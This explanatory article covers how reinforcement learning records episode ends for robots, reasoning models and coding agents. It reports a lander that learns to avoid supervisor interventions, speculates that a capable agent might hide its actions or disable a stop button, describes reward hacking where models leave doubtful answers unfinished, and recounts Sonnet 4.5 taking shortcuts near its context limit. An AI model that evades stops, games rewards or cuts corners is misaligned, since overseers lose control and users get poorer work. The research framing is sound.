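To catch such errors, they recommend recording every step twice, once beside the environment and once beside the learning program, and comparing the records. In their tests, this found every fault in the data between the two, and on the one task they timed, it added a median of 3% to the training time. The comparison cannot detect a timeout that the environment labels wrongly, because both records would contain the same wrong label.

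## Robots stopped by a person or a collision

A time limit arrives at the same step whatever the robot does, but stops by a supervisor and crashes depend on the robot's actions, so the robot can change how often they happen. If an error in the records makes the learning algorithm give these stops the wrong value, the robot has an incentive to avoid or provoke them, even though nobody put that incentive in the reward.

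### The hidden price of a stop

If a robot earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 and could carry on indefinitely, its state is worth 100 points. If a supervisor stops it and the program records a termination, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, as with a mislabelled timeout. The stop then acts as a 99-point penalty, although the reward doesn't include one.

A hidden penalty of this size can lead the robot to avoid its task. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of being stopped at each step while it works. If a stop counts as a termination, working is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points. If the robot can also earn 0.6 points per step by dawdling where the supervisor never steps in, dawdling is worth 60 points, so it dawdles. The robot works if a stop counts as a truncation, because working is then worth 100 points.

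*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports this effect in a simulated lunar lander. The lander starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations. A supervisor can then stop any flight but cannot show the lander what to do instead. The training algorithm normally gives a reward of −1 for each stop and also pulls the lander towards its earlier policy. To test the effect of termination alone, the researchers set the −1 to zero and recorded each stop as a termination. The lander still learned to avoid interventions, and its rate of successful landings collapsed, even though it had no reward to learn from and should have kept its earlier policy.

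According to the paper, when a flight ends early the agent loses every later reward, and this loss overwhelms the pull towards the earlier policy. The lander's rewards were not 1 point per step, so the loss of 99 is only an illustration.

### Recording the stop as a truncation

The researchers' remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping, which changes the target for the last step from −1 to −1 + γv(s′), so the penalty for the stop is only the 1 point that the designer chose. Another reason for the change is that the algorithm's proofs assume the supervisor does not alter how the environment responds to actions.

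With stops recorded in this way, the lander succeeded in 99% of tests, all run without a supervisor. The simulated supervisor stopped a flight when the lander's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Delaying each stop by up to 64 steps after the mistake did not change the success rate.

A comparison method without the pull towards the earlier policy succeeded 62% of the time when stops were immediate and 1% when they were delayed by 32 steps. In another test, the supervisor stopped only landers that descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained with the comparison method learned to stay away from the ground. Truncation removes an unintended penalty, but a robot whose only goal is to avoid stops can still avoid them without doing its task.

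The full method also worked when the supervisor stopped good flights by mistake. When these false alarms interrupted 90% of good flights, the lander still learned to succeed 91% of the time. At 99%, its success rate fell to 61%. The paper attributes the decline to a shortage of data from the later part of flights.

These supervisors were all programs, but *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people with some experience of remote-controlled robots to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8 to 69.9% of cases. A person's decision to intervene is therefore useful but noisy evidence of a mistake, and a hidden penalty of 99 points would give it far too much weight.

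A designer can penalize interventions explicitly in the reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for the step just before a person takes over, and smaller amounts for the steps before that, because earlier actions are less likely to have caused the intervention. It penalizes only the first few interventions in each episode so that the penalties do not outweigh the task reward.

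### When every step costs something

Designers often subtract a point per step to make a robot hurry. A final stop then saves the robot from further losses:

| Reward per step | Value of carrying on | Stop recorded as termination | Stop recorded as truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| −1 | −100 | −1 | −100 |

In the lower row, a robot that cannot finish gains 99 points by getting its supervisor to stop it. Treating the stop as a truncation removes this incentive too, because being stopped is then worth the same as carrying on.

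In a task that never ends, adding 2 points to every reward would raise every value by 200 and change no decision. If stops count as terminations, the same addition turns the lower row into the upper one, and a robot that provoked stops now avoids them. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes how an agent avoids endings, even successful ones, when rewards are always positive, and returns to endings it has already found, even failures, when rewards are always negative.

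The problem is common in imitation learning, where some algorithms infer a reward function from demonstrations and the inferred rewards may all have the same sign. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that test for it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should end the episode at once. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well in the second task without learning anything from the demonstrations, but does badly in the first.

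*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in small grid worlds. With positive rewards, agents ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode before the limit. In a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could be positive or negative. Designers can also use the bias deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses only negative rewards for a landing task because, when an episode of that task ends, the landing has usually succeeded.

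Over many flights, the lander's value estimates fell for actions that tended to come before a stop, and it took those actions less often. The experiment shows that a label in the training data can produce this behaviour in an agent that has no concept of a supervisor and understands nothing about stops. Since a change of sign can reverse the behaviour, a lander that avoids stops need not have any wish to keep running.

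The experiment is much weaker evidence about an agent that does understand stops. Such an agent could foresee a stop it had never experienced, and it might hide what it was doing or disable the button, while the lander could only fly differently. The experiment also doesn't show that truncation would make a more capable agent indifferent to stops. Truncation changes the values the critic learns, but an agent that plans from its own knowledge of the world might still predict that a stop would end its work.

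### Crashes that a car can drive away from

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a slippery indoor track. When the car hit a wall, a fixed controller backed it away, and then the learned policy took over again. The reward already penalized crashes in proportion to speed. But the usual method also records a crash as a termination, so the value estimate leaves out everything the car earns after it recovers. Honda and colleagues call this loss a *hidden collision penalty*.

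A plain truncation would be wrong too, because recovery takes time in which the car earns nothing. ReBound treats the crash and the recovery as a single long step. If recovery takes m steps, the target is

y = r + γᵐ⁺¹v(s″)

where s″ is the state in which the car starts driving again. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. If driving on from s″ is worth 100 points and γ is 0.99, the three treatments compare as follows:

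| How the program records the crash | Future value counted | Value lost compared with instant recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 99 |
| One long step (ReBound) | 68 | 31 |
| Timeout, with recovery counted as instant | 99 | 0 |

The hidden penalty is largest when the car recovers fastest, because the termination then discards the most value. If recovery took 640 steps, the future after the crash would be worth less than 1 point, so a termination would be nearly correct.

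The researchers tested the finished policies on three simulated courses, using five training runs per method and ending each test after 500 steps or at the first crash. The table gives the average return, with the share of tests that ended in a crash in brackets:

| Course | Termination | Timeout | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
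| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Cars trained with the timeout treatment drove too aggressively, as expected when recovery carries no penalty. More surprisingly, the termination treatment, which has the heaviest penalty, led to more crashes than ReBound. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the critic. With terminations, the correct value falls almost to zero just before a crash. The critic smoothed out this sharp drop, so its estimates were poor where fast driving most depends on them. With ReBound, the value falls by only about a third, which the critic could learn more accurately.

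ReBound's gains required both the new target and a second change, which subtracts a running average from every reward to keep the values in an endless task from growing large and unstable. Without the subtraction, ReBound scored below the termination treatment on all three courses. Subtracting the average while still recording crashes as terminations also lowered the scores. With another learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, ReBound raised the return on two courses but cut it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third.

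On the real track, the car trained with ReBound averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for the car trained with terminations. Each method had only one training run there, so chance may account for part of the gap. The approach also assumes that the car can always recover, but a crash that wrecks the car is a true ending.

In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided separately when to reset a robot and how to record its crash. In their simulations, a robot navigating around obstacles could continue after one collision and returned to the start only after a second. They still recorded every collision as a termination, because any collision counts as failure when the robot is in use. Over ten training runs, average success in an unfamiliar environment rose from 74% to 80%. Allowing 50 collisions per episode worked worse than resetting after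 the first, probably because near-identical crashes filled the stored data.

Honda and colleagues also ended a test at any crash, but their car learned best when its value estimates included the rewards expected after the crash. The rule for ending a test therefore doesn't determine how crashes should be recorded in training. The two projects used different tasks and algorithms, so their results don't show which approach is better in general.

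### Recorded trials that ran out of time

Counting every timeout as a failure can also mislead people who evaluate a finished robot. Suppose a robot completes 50 of 100 trials within 250 steps and would have completed another 20 with more time. If the robot will also be limited to 250 steps in use, its success rate is 50%. If the testers set the limit only for convenience, the better figure is 70%.

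Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, try to correct this bias using recordings alone. Their method estimates how close a robot is to completing its task at each moment of a trial. It starts with successful trials, where the number of steps left until success, k, is known afterwards, and assigns each moment the value

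V = 1 − 2γᵏ

The value is −1 at success and rises towards 1 the further away success is. With γ = 0.99, a robot 50 steps from success gets −0.21. A timed-out trial would normally get 1 throughout. But if one of its moments resembles a moment in a successful trial, the method gives it the lower value from that trial and passes this value back to earlier moments. A robot that drops a bowl, picks it up again and then runs out of time therefore gets credit for coming close to success.

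The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm moving a bowl, another fitting a square nut onto a peg, and a real arm folding a towel under a person's remote control. They measured how often, in successful trials, the method predicted that the robot would finish in the time it actually took. The method beat all the alternatives in all three tasks, and its score for the towel was more than twice the next best. It helped less with the nut, because the robot never recovered after dropping it and there were few near-successes to credit.

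For timed-out trials, the researchers checked how often the method predicted that the robot could not succeed within the usual time for the task. The method did slightly worse than the alternatives on this measure. This is partly because it is over-optimistic, since a hopeless situation can look much like a promising one on camera. But the method also scores lower for any favourable estimate in a timed-out trial, including any in which the robot was about to succeed. The researchers would have to let some of those trials continue to find out which estimates were right.

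## Language models whose answers are cut off at a length limit

A language model that reaches its length limit in the middle of a calculation has usually given no answer, whereas a robot that runs out of time in a trial may have come visibly close to success. The model's trainers have to decide how to score the unfinished attempt, and their decision affects how long its answers become. In one set of experiments, a common way of handling unfinished answers led a model to leave nearly all its answers unfinished.

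### An answer as an episode

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *reasoning model* writes its working at length before giving a final answer. When trainers apply reinforcement learning to such a model, each token is an action, the state is the question plus the text so far, and an episode is one response. At the end, a program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases, and returns a single reward.

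Long answers take a lot of computing time, so trainers set a maximum length, often between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. When an answer reaches the limit, the software stops it, even in mid-sentence. In *PAEC* (2026), whose limit was below 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of the answers hit it early in training. With reasoning models that already write at length, a limit of about 8,000 tokens can cut off 30 to 40% of answers at first.

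Cutting off an answer at a length limit, like a timeout, can be either a termination or a truncation. It is a termination if the model's users will face the same limit, since an unfinished answer is useless to them. If the trainers chose a short limit to save computing time and users will allow longer answers, it is a truncation, because the model might have gone on to a correct answer.

A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so it can in principle learn roughly when a fixed limit will arrive. *PAEC* reports that the share of cut-off answers fell during training and attributes this to the model adapting to the limit.

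### Three ways to score a cut answer

When an answer is cut off at the length limit, trainers can score it as a failure, leave it out of the update (*overlong filtering*), or estimate the reward it would have received with more space, as partial-episode bootstrapping does for robots.

Many trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like PPO but has no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

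A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question. Four are correct, two are wrong, and four reach the limit. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the treatments give these advantages:

| Treatment of cut answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
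| Leave out of the update, but count as failures in the mean | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Leave out of both the update and the mean | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Estimate a 50% chance of success | +1.07 | −1.60 | −0.27 |

Scoring a cut-off answer as a failure assumes that it had no chance of success. Leaving it out has the same effect on that answer as assuming it was as good as the group's average. The better choice therefore depends on how good the cut-off answers would have been if they had been finished.

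Partial-episode bootstrapping needs an estimate of the value of the last state reached, which in PPO comes from the critic. GRPO cannot estimate this value itself, because its group mean estimates the model's success rate before the first token. That mean is the same whether a particular answer was one line from the solution or had no chance of reaching it.

Trainers could get the estimate by letting the model continue each cut answer many times and counting the successes. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) ran 32 continuations from each of several points in a model's answers to maths problems to find out how early the outcome is settled. The success rate often levelled off well before the end, so an estimate made at the cut could be informative. But if 40 answers in every 100 hit the limit, 32 continuations of each would add 1,280 runs, all of them going past the limit that the trainers set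 to save computing time.

A critic does not fully solve the problem either. If every answer stops at token 8,192, the critic has no data on what would follow, just as the agent in the corridor had none on acting from cell 3. The critic would have to estimate the value at the cutoff from any resemblance between the text so far and earlier stages of other answers.

### The noise from penalizing sound reasoning

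Overlong filtering became widely known through *DAPO*, a training system that Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published in March 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, on maths problems. Correct answers earned 1 and all others earned −1, including answers cut off at the length limit.

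Yu and colleagues object that penalizing cut-off answers can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so 20,000 tokens of correct algebra that hit the limit get the same negative signal as 20,000 tokens of nonsense. This can make it harder for the model to learn which reasoning is valid. When they left cut-off answers out of the update, training became much more stable and scores rose.

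They also introduced a graded penalty, which they call Soft Overlong Punishment. It adds a second number to the reward, depending on the answer's length L:

penalty = 0, if L ≤ 16,384

penalty = (16,384 − L)/4,096, if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480

penalty = −1, if L > 20,480

The software stops every answer at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that only just fits earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns. Without the penalty, the same reasoning would earn 1 if it fit within the limit and −1 if it ran slightly over. The penalty makes the reward fall gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

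Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Training method | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + more room for unlikely tokens to become likelier | 38 | 2 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token, whatever the answer's length | 42 | 1 |
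| + skipping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

The final score beat the 47 that the company DeepSeek had reached with the same starting model, and took half as many training steps.

The competition has few questions, so chance affects the scores. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts at 1.2 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores is about 1.7 points. The 6-point gain from filtering is well above that, but the 3-point gain from the graded penalty is less certain. The gains also depend on the order of the changes. Filtering was added first, when training was least stable, and might have helped less if it had been added last.

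### Penalties that made answers shorter

Two months later, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a model that already reasoned at length in stages, first with a limit of 8K tokens and then with higher limits. At the start of training, about 40% of answers hit the 8K limit.

They show that if cut answers earn 0, a model's average score on a question is a product:

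score = chance of finishing × accuracy when finished

A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right scores 42%. If it learns to finish 80% and gets 60% of those right, it scores 48%. Similarly, in the first 100 steps of training, the model's overall score rose because it finished more often, even though its accuracy on finished answers fell sharply. Some of that fall may come from harder questions, whose answers had previously been cut off. After step 100, accuracy on finished answers also began to improve.

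To make training concentrate on accuracy, He and colleagues tried both kinds of filtering in the table of advantages. When they left cut answers out of both the mean and the update, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but so did the share of cut answers, and the overall score fell. They regard this as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model does well on the quantity it is trained to increase without doing what its trainers want. Leaving cut answers out of the update but keeping them in the mean gave results between these and those without filtering.

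The table shows why. If the mean covers only the six finished answers, their advantages average zero, so the update makes some of them more likely and others less likely, with no overall push towards finishing. If the mean also includes the four cut-off answers, counted as failures, the finished answers' advantages average +0.54, so the update makes finishing more likely even though it leaves out the cut-off answers.

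Filtering brought no lasting benefit. When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32K tokens, which few answers reach, all three versions had the same accuracy. However, scoring cut-off answers as failures shortened the average answer to an AIME 2024 question from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy.

A model trained to be brief could still think at length when given more space. When the limit rose, its answers became both longer and more accurate. In a separate comparison, a model that began with an 8K limit and moved to 16K reached about 60% accuracy on AIME 2024, the same as one trained at 16K throughout, and its training took around 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. He and colleagues therefore used no filtering in their final method.

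### Why the best treatment may depend on the limit

Liu and colleagues, at Nvidia, compared training with and without filtering at four successive limits. Each stage began from the better of the two models from the stage before, and all the tests allowed 32K tokens. Filtering helped noticeably at 8K, where about 30% of answers were initially cut. It helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K, and did harm at 32K. For the last stage they also tested the models with 64K tokens:

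| Test | 32K, filtered | 32K, unfiltered | 64K, filtered | 64K, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The unfiltered model scored higher in all eight comparisons, but the gaps in maths were small. With 64 attempts per question, the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score is 0.7, so a difference of 1.2 could easily be chance. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming test is the clearest sign that filtering did harm.

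One explanation is that answers cut at 8K differ from those cut at 32K. Many answers cut at 8K would have been correct with more space, so scoring them as failures is often wrong. Fewer answers are cut at 32K, and most of those are not close to finishing. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that raising the limit in tests from 32K to 64K barely reduced the share of cut answers. If an answer is still unfinished at 64K, its chance of success, realistically estimated at 32K, is low, so scoring it as a failure is nearly right. The paper investigated why very long answers score worse and did not compare training methods, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

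The limit also served a different purpose in each stage. In the 8K stage, the training limit was a quarter of the test limit, so a cut was a truncation. In the 32K stage, the two limits were the same, so an unfinished answer would also fail the test, and the penalty taught the model a useful skill, finishing within the space available. Liu and colleagues attribute the unfiltered model's advantage to its more concise answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it stayed ahead when both models had 64K tokens. This result also goes against an earlier claim by the developers of the DeepCoder model that filtering during training helps a model use longer limits later.

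Neither explanation accounts for why Liu and colleagues found a benefit from filtering at the 8K stage while He and colleagues found none, when both tested at a limit of 32K. The two teams used different starting models and different questions. Liu and colleagues chose fairly easy questions for this stage, most of which a much larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so an answer cut off at 8K may have been wordy rather than wrong. They also describe filtering only as masking the whole answer, so they may have treated the group mean differently from He and colleagues.

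Both teams found that an early stage with a tight limit was useful, even though the limit makes many rewards wrong. In Liu and colleagues' training, the 8K stage shortened the average answer from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. But after the following 16K stage the score was 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. They suggest that the tight limit forces the model to compress its reasoning, which helps it on hard problems once it has more space.

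### When unfinished answers cost nothing

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found in September 2026 that filtering can fail badly in PPO. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, on open-ended programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The language model is the actor here, alongside a separate critic, and the researchers compared three ways of treating cut answers:

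| Cut answers left out of | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither part | The reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Both actor and critic | Finished answers improved, but the share of cut answers approached 1 |
| The actor only | Highest reward overall, with one late spike in cut answers |

Leaving cut answers out of both parts changes what the model is trained to do. Suppose that one version of a model finishes 90% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, while another finishes 20% and gets 90% of those right:

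| | Finished | Accuracy when finished | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Second version | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The first version is three times as useful as the second. But if training leaves out answers that are cut off, only the middle column counts, and the second version looks better. A model can move towards the second version by finishing easy attempts and letting doubtful ones run into the limit, where training doesn't penalize them.

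Zhou and colleagues prove this for a single question. A critic trained only on finished answers learns their average reward, m. A finished answer with reward R then has an advantage of R − m, which averages to zero over finished answers. The expected update to the actor is exactly the one that increases m, with no term for the chance of finishing. The proof treats a whole answer as one action and assumes an accurate critic. The result may not hold exactly for token-by-token updates, but the experiment's results were in the predicted direction.

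If the critic is also trained on the cut-off answers, it learns the average over all answers instead. That average is 0.54 for the first version of the model, whose finished answers average 0.60 and so have an average advantage of 0.06. For the second version, the overall average is 0.18, and finished answers have an average advantage of 0.72. The update therefore pushes the model more strongly toward finishing its answers when more of them are cut off.

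This is the same difference that He and colleagues saw between their two kinds of filtering. GRPO's group mean serves the same purpose as PPO's critic, and in both methods the share of cut-off answers rose when the baseline included only finished answers. The problem therefore comes from the choice of baseline rather than from having a critic.

Zhou and colleagues also show that filtering only the actor still distorts the update, by at most a constant times the share of answers cut off. If 3% of answers are cut off instead of 30%, this maximum is ten times smaller. This fits the finding that filtering made little difference at the 24K limit, where presumably fewer answers were cut off.

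Filtering the actor alone did not make training reliable. On maths problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it matched unfiltered training for a while and then collapsed. *EasyPPO* therefore adds two changes to the critic. It gives less weight to questions whose rewards vary widely, and it updates the critic in four smaller batches so that an extreme answer affects fewer of the others. The best test scores were:

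| Task | PPO without filtering | Actor-only filtering | *EasyPPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended programming | 12.90 | 13.91 | 14.82 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.06 | 60.73 | 65.52 |
| Questions that require searching | 39.48 | 41.74 | 43.22 |

These results come from one training run per method and task. On the programming task, the researchers ran *EasyPPO* and actor-only filtering three times each. Two of the runs with actor-only filtering alone collapsed, while none of the *EasyPPO* runs did. The evidence against filtering both the actor and the critic is strong, since the share of cut-off answers also rose on the maths task. The evidence that actor-only filtering beats no filtering is mixed, because it scored lower on AIME 2024.

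### Filtering only some cut answers

According to Zhou and colleagues, methods without a critic still commonly leave cut-off answers out of training. They cite Nemotron-Cascade, a model from late 2025, whose developers left these answers out during a stage of maths training with a 24K-token limit. Several of those developers had also worked on *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which found that leaving them out made almost no difference at that limit.

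Trainers can also exclude only some of the cut answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains models to write code, excludes a cut answer only if it meets several conditions, including not being already incorrect and not repeating itself. An answer stuck in a loop still counts as a failure. This roughly matches the third treatment, since it separates answers that might have succeeded from those that almost certainly would not have.

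In that paper's tests, excluding every cut answer made performance rise quickly and then decline. Excluding fewer slowed the early gains but led to a higher peak. Selective exclusion was more stable and had better final performance than excluding all or none. The more answers the researchers excluded, the faster the model's answers lengthened towards the limit. Excluding 30% made them lengthen about as fast as excluding all.

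### Agents that take several turns

A language model that searches the web or edits a program works in turns. It writes some text, a tool returns a result, and the model continues. Such an agent can run out of tokens, turns or time. If a slow server uses up the time, scoring the run as a failure penalizes actions that didn't cause the delay.

The search task in the *EasyPPO* experiments has a length limit of 4,096 tokens. Ordinary PPO's scores rose at first, then fell to nearly zero on all seven sets of test questions. PPO with actor-only filtering reached a higher best score but then also fell to nearly zero. *EasyPPO* did not collapse. Zhou and colleagues did not report a run on this task with both the actor and the critic filtered, so the experiment does not show whether a search agent would also learn to leave its work unfinished.

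Trainers sometimes stop a run early on purpose. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) studies agents that gather information over several turns and may lose track of what they have learned. The method cuts off a run when the agent seems to have stalled for a set number of turns. Stopping too late lets the agent's errors accumulate, while stopping too soon removes useful early exploration. On one task, cutting off a similar share of runs at random led to worse final performance, so the benefit came from the timing of the cutoffs and not simply from shorter episodes.

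## Language-model agents near a token limit or a deadline

Length limits affect language models in use as well as in training. A coding agent may work for hours, and all the text it reads and writes takes up limited space. In 2025, developers noticed one model rushing its work when it estimated that this space was nearly gone, even when plenty remained. In other experiments, agents made the opposite mistake and let a deadline pass because nothing reminded them of it.

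### The context window as a time limit

A model's *context window* is all the text it can refer to while writing, including the text it is producing. According to Anthropic's guide *Context windows*, the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model has a window of 200,000 tokens, and several newer models have 1 million. The agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, every message, every file it has read and its own reasoning all count toward this limit. If the window fills while the model is writing, the software stops it.

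A token limit works much like a limit of T steps, except that the agent influences how many steps it gets. If the instructions take 20,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and each step uses 3,000, the agent has 60 steps. If it reads only the relevant parts of files and uses 2,000 tokens per step, it has 90.

Reaching the end of the context window is a termination if the work stops there, but a truncation if the developer lets the agent continue from a summary or hands the job to a new agent. An agent that rushes before a truncation lowers the quality of its work for no benefit.

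According to Anthropic's guide, accuracy also declines as the amount of text in the window grows, an effect known as *context rot*. Mistakes near the limit are therefore not enough to show that the agent is responding to it.

### Rushed work in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known example comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model settled on fixes more quickly as it approached the limit of its context window, and began summarizing its progress without being told to. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the limit, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name describes behaviour and is not evidence that the model feels anything.

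The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Suppose a model starts wrapping up when it estimates that it has 20,000 tokens left, but its estimates are 40,000 too low. It would then start wrapping up with 60,000 tokens left, or 30% of a 200,000-token window. The Hopper would likewise start its photo finish too early if its clock ran fast.

Cognition first told the model at the start of the prompt not to stop early. That was not enough, so it repeated the instruction at the end. It then found a simpler remedy. It enabled a test version of the model with a 1-million-token window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens, and after that the model behaved normally.

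This may have worked because of how Claude learns about its context window. Anthropic describes automatic messages that give Sonnet 4.5 its window size at the start and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. If those messages were based on the enabled window, an agent that had used 150,000 tokens would read that it had 850,000 left instead of 50,000. Cognition does not discuss these messages, so it remains unclear why the model's estimates were too low.

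The remedy is also the best evidence about the cause. It changed how far away the end appeared, but the agent could still use no more tokens than before. The amount of text therefore stayed about the same, and context rot should have been just as bad. This suggests that the agent's estimate of its remaining time drove the shortcuts.

This resembles a controlled experiment, but Cognition published no task counts, failure rates or side-by-side results. Enabling the larger window may have changed something else about how the model ran.

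Early in the window, the model also tended to run several commands or read several files at once, which used up tokens quickly. It became more cautious near the limit. It wrote more notes to itself as space ran out, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Notes are useful if another agent will continue the work, but these left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

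Cognition infers from these habits that Anthropic trained the model to keep track of its token use. Training that scores cut-off answers as failures could also teach a model to finish early. So could the human writing about deadlines in any large collection of training text. Observing the finished model is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Summaries, fresh starts and a newer model

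Anthropic's engineers found the same behaviour in their work. In a 2026 post about agents that build whole applications over several hours, Anthropic compares two ways to continue once the context window is full. With *compaction*, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and the same agent carries on. With a *context reset*, a new agent starts with an empty window and a handoff document describing the state of the work and the next steps.

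Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early with compaction. Resets worked better, but they made the system slower and more complicated and used extra tokens. They also depend on a good handoff document, and Cognition had found the model's own notes incomplete. A reset both removes the approaching limit and reduces context rot, so it is unclear how much each effect contributed to the improvement.

The same post reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone, and calls the resets "dead weight".

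Neither post reports how often either model stopped early or explains what changed in training. Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so comparing them does not show how to fix the problem. Two companies independently described the same problem in Sonnet 4.5, so it was probably real. The change with Opus 4.5 shows that an end-of-episode effect in one model may not appear in the next, so developers need to retest their workarounds with each new model.

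### A countdown that the developer sets

Newer Claude models, from Opus 4.7 on, no longer receive automatic messages about their context window. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, still in testing, that instead lets developers give many of these models a token budget for a particular job. The software inserts a running countdown into the conversation, and the model uses it to decide what to do first and when to finish. This makes the model time-aware in the same sense as Pardo and colleagues' robots, except that the countdown is in tokens instead of steps.

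The budget covers everything the model does in response to one request from the user, including its reasoning, its use of tools, the results it reads and its final answer. Programs usually resend the whole conversation each time a tool returns a result, but the countdown subtracts only what is new. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check some software for security problems:

| Stage | New tokens | Countdown afterwards |
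|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and first command | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Result (2,800), then reasoning and second command (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| Result (1,200), then final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

A programming mistake can make this countdown too low. The feature has an optional setting for the remaining budget, meant for programs that replace earlier messages with their own summary. A program that lowers this number after every step while still resending the full conversation would count the same tokens twice. After the first stage above, the program would set the remaining budget to 95,000 tokens, the software would subtract the 5,000 again, and the countdown would show about 90,000. The agent might then finish too early even if it responded sensibly to the countdown.

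The budget is advisory, so the model may go over it to complete an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt, such as a half-finished change to a set of files. The software enforces a separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens per request, by cutting the model off when it reaches that number. Anthropic recommends using both, with the budget as a target and the maximum as a safeguard against runaway costs.

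An agent should report its findings and progress before its token budget runs out instead of stopping in the middle of an action, so it needs to save some tokens for the report. If a report takes 6,000 tokens and each further check takes 4,000, an agent with 9,000 left should start writing, because another check would leave only 5,000.

Finishing gracefully is an end-of-episode effect that developers want, but it is hard to get without the shortcuts seen in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's guide notes that models which adjust how much they reason do less of it as the budget runs down, so their last decisions may get less thought than their first. The guide doesn't measure how this affects the quality of the work. It advises developers to record how many tokens their tasks normally use and to start with a budget that would cover 99% of those tasks.

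### Knowing how much work is left

A countdown shows an agent its remaining allowance, but the agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the job will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, make this estimate. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

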